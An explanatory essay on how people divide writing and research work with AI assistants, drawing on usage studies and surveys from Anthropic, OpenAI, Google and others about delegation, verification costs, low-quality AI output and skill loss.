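Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) counts a conversation as automated when the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. This includes direct instructions, such as to translate a document, and feedback loops, such as asking for an edit to an email and then for a more casual version. The January edition describes collaborative conversations, which Anthropic calls augmentation, as those in which the user learns something, works through a task in several rounds or gets feedback.

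Collaborative conversations made up 53% of use on the Claude.ai website in February 2026, up from 52% in November, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic classed 77% of use as automated in September 2025, compared with about half on the website. The business figure fell sharply over the following winter.

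These labels only roughly match how much people delegate. A conversation counts as automated when someone asks for three versions of an email, even though they have probably read each one closely, and as collaborative when someone asks for feedback on a report and pastes in the suggestions unread. The records also end with the chat, so they don't show whether the user opened the sources afterwards.

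In the June report, Claude produced documents and reports in 20% of work conversations, explanations in 9%, email drafts in 7%, and analyses and summaries in 6%. How much people delegate depends heavily on the product they use. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in Claude's chat and office products. In Claude Code, which can work for hours alone, the median session had a single human prompt. The requests were similar, and Claude still had more autonomy in Claude Code when Anthropic compared conversations that used the same model, though the gap was smaller. A single prompt can still contain much human judgement if it comes with notes, sources and instructions.

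The best-known figures on writing come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI and several universities. Writing accounted for about 40% of work-related messages in mid-2025. In about two-thirds of all writing messages, including personal ones, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, for example by editing, criticising or translating it. They could therefore compare the result with the original.

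### What scientists hand over

More recently, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication another 27% (孙, 2026, *科学家拿AI干什么？OpenAI新报告揭秘*). After about a third of requests, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer. They did this most often for writing (38%) and, within the same kind of task, more often for requests that needed greater expertise. Some will also have checked answers without mentioning it in the chat, so the true rate of checking is probably higher.

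Scientists usually bring their own ideas to ChatGPT. They asked it to refine an idea they already had in 36% of their messages about research ideas, gave it a specific problem in 35%, and asked it to propose a research question in 23%.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions from August and September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) compares these sessions with Anthropic's estimates of how researchers spend their time:

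| Research task | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions | Researchers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 33.7% | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Data gathering | 11.5% | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 4.2% | 2.1% | 7.1% |

Writing accounted for another 32.0% of Claude sessions, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). The 528 scientists in an accompanying survey ranked ideas as the most important activity for research results, followed by data gathering, but they used Claude least for these activities. Much data gathering is physical work. Anthropic suggests that some scientists prefer to develop ideas themselves, and that others do it in sessions the classifier labelled as something else.

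In OpenAI's study, 68% of scientists used ChatGPT for research ideas, meaning they sent at least three such messages during the study. This is compatible with Anthropic's 4.2%, which is a share of sessions rather than people, because most scientists could ask for help with an idea now and then while spending nearly all their sessions on other things.

Checking AI output takes up some of the time saved. In OpenAI's survey of 251 of the scientists, the most commonly named difficulty was the time needed to check and correct answers, named by 45.4%. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, found that scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week but had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and wanted more help verifying outputs.

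All three companies sell the products they studied. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports further objections to OpenAI's study: participants signed up because they were interested in AI, nobody read the messages to verify the automatic labels, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

### What people say they can delegate

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and held 53 interviews. It published the results that December. Staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. But they typically said they could fully delegate only 0–20% of their work.

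The 0–20% range was probably the lowest answer available. In the questionnaire for Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the same question about the following year has five answer bands, starting with 0–20%. Someone who could delegate nothing would choose the same band as someone who could delegate a fifth of their work, so the result doesn't mean that staff delegated 20%.

Staff at an AI company handed AI tasks that were easy to check, had low stakes or were boring. They tended to keep decisions that depended on taste or on knowledge of the organisation. Their answers are weak evidence about how other professions divide writing with AI, because most of their work is programming, and they know the company's product unusually well and have reasons to think highly of it.

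Anthropic's AI interviewer also questioned 125 scientists and 125 creative workers. The scientists used AI mainly for literature reviews, code and drafting, and in 79% of the interviews they cited trust and reliability as an obstacle to using it for more tasks. One researcher objected that confirming every detail defeats the purpose of using an agent. The creative workers all wanted to stay in control of their work, but many admitted that AI had sometimes made the creative decisions.

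Shao, Zope and colleagues, in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), measured such wishes on a five-level scale:

| Level | Human involvement |
|---|---|
| H1 | None: the AI does the whole task |
| H2 | A little input at a few points |
| H3 | An equal partnership |
| H4 | The AI needs human input to succeed |
| H5 | The AI cannot work without continuous human involvement |

A study asked 1,500 American workers what level of human involvement they wanted for tasks in their own jobs, and asked AI experts what level the technology required. The comparison covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. In 45% of occupations, workers most often wanted H3, an equal partnership between human and AI. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary.

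Workers may enjoy a task or fear losing their job, but they may also know things about the task that the experts don't. Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 Claude users supports the last explanation. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do alone about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement and awareness of context. The experts in Shao and colleagues' study rated tasks in 2025, and AI has improved so much since then that they would probably put many tasks at a lower level now.

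About half of the Claude users in the June survey said that AI could handle at least 30% of their work. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* overstates this result, although it reports the figures: 33% of users chose 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% chose 60% to 90%, and about 4% chose nearly all. Even these estimates are higher than the share of each occupation's tasks that appears in Claude's records, partly because the people surveyed use AI more than most.

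### Delegating what is cheap to verify

The reasons Anthropic's staff gave suggest that, as a rule of thumb, people delegate work that is easy to check. This follows from the condition for saving time. An easy check shortens the review, low stakes limit the harm from a missed error, and boredom makes people less willing to do the task by hand. The rule also fits the scientists, who can test a piece of code in minutes but might need months to test a hypothesis.

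Some people keep tasks that they could delegate to AI with little effort. A poet can judge a machine-written line in seconds and still want to write the poem herself, and some scientists feel the same way about coming up with ideas.

Others delegate work that is hard to check. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, as 许 reports, although many journals restrict or forbid AI in peer review. To check a review properly, the scientist has to read the paper, which is most of the work of reviewing it. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, Anthropic's engineers also used Claude for technical tasks beyond their usual expertise, where they were least able to judge the result. They could run the code to see whether it worked, but that might not reveal a security hole.

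Checking an AI's grammar corrections can be harder than it seems, even for an author who knows what the text should mean, because the edits can change the text's position. Torres (2026), in *No. 024*, a newsletter on AI in science, describes research from Princeton and the University of California San Diego in which grammar-only edits by language models raised the number of essays taking a neutral position by nearly 70%. An author who checks only whether each sentence reads well could miss that the edited essay no longer takes a side. Comparing the edited essay with the original would catch this but takes longer.

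It is therefore more accurate to say that people delegate what *looks* easy to verify. Le and Kunz's experiments on accountability suggest that people also delegate when they expect no one to hold them responsible for checking the work. Some tasks have no human version to compare with. Of the work Anthropic's staff did with Claude, 27% would otherwise not have happened, according to Briefly's *Anthropic studied its own engineers to see how AI is changing work*. A light check can be reasonable for such work if nobody relies on the work for an important decision, since an imperfect dashboard, for example, may be better than none.

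### The cost to the people who receive the text

Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a survey of how people split tasks with AI, found that workers used 66% of AI outputs as they were or with minor revisions and made more extensive revisions to another 27%. The light editing could mean that the drafts were good, or that nobody checked them closely, leaving the next reader to do it.

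The best-known estimate of the time lost to poor AI-generated work comes from a September 2025 survey of 1,150 full-time American employees by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues described it in *Harvard Business Review*, using the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In the previous month, 40% of respondents had received workslop, and they spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance. If a sender saved half an hour by not checking the work, the sender and recipient together would lose nearly an hour and a half.

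BetterUp sells coaching and training to employers, so it benefits if employers see workslop as a serious problem. The respondents estimated their own time and decided what counted as workslop. Some of what they blamed on AI may have been ordinary bad work by colleagues. The survey is better evidence that the problem is common than of how many minutes it takes.

Programming has better records, because teams log who proposed each change and whether anyone later reversed it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Each change still needs a review, and people at the firm had no more time than before.

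Anthropic's own staff have reached a similar limit. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents that staff ran interactively were running for six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) reports that the share of working time staff spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and that interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the 80% as a share of delays rather than of session time, which would be a weaker finding.

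A waiting agent isn't necessarily a problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Anthropic's study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that outside researchers have also questioned the company's motives for publishing the study shortly before an expected stock market listing.

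As in the study by He and colleagues, the extra output at Anthropic did not come with more reversals, and teams deleted or reversed code by agents about as often as code by people. This is encouraging, but a team that had stopped reading closely could also have a low reversal rate, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the code. There is even less evidence for reports and memos, because few organisations record which paragraphs turned out to be wrong.

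### Keeping the skill to review

People have usually learned to review work by doing that work themselves. If they delegate it, they may lose the ability to review it or never acquire it. Some of Anthropic's staff worried about the "atrophy of deeper skillsets" needed to write and check code. One said that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something".

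A randomised trial supports the concern about learners. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The largest difference was on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer needs. But participants who asked the assistant for explanations did well, so the way they used it seems to have mattered. The trial didn't measure learning over months.

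Experts may lose skill too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth of the relevant type in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign AI at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

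Evidence on research writing is less direct. *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026) found AI-generated writing in 29% of American science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026, while fewer than 5% disclosed any use of AI. Graduates whose dissertations contained AI-generated writing were less likely to go into academic research than others from the same programme and year. Gross and colleagues conclude that AI appears to be displacing some of the work through which scientists develop expertise. However, the study did not test students' skills, and those who already planned to work in industry may have cared less about the writing.

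In Anthropic's June survey, 68% of users said they learned more with AI, and those who automated most said so about as often as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that users were assessing themselves and that their skills could still be eroding. The *DeepFact* experiment is better evidence that people can review work without fully mastering the task, because its specialists missed many errors alone but judged well once an AI checker had raised an objection. However, those specialists had all published research, so the experiment doesn't show that someone who had never done the work could judge the objections equally well.

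The junior share of Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to PyTorchKR, and hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and less on the ability to do the work. If other employers do the same, fewer people will get the junior jobs where reviewers have traditionally learned to spot errors. Some of Anthropic's engineers told the company that they occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay in practice, even when they know Claude could solve it.
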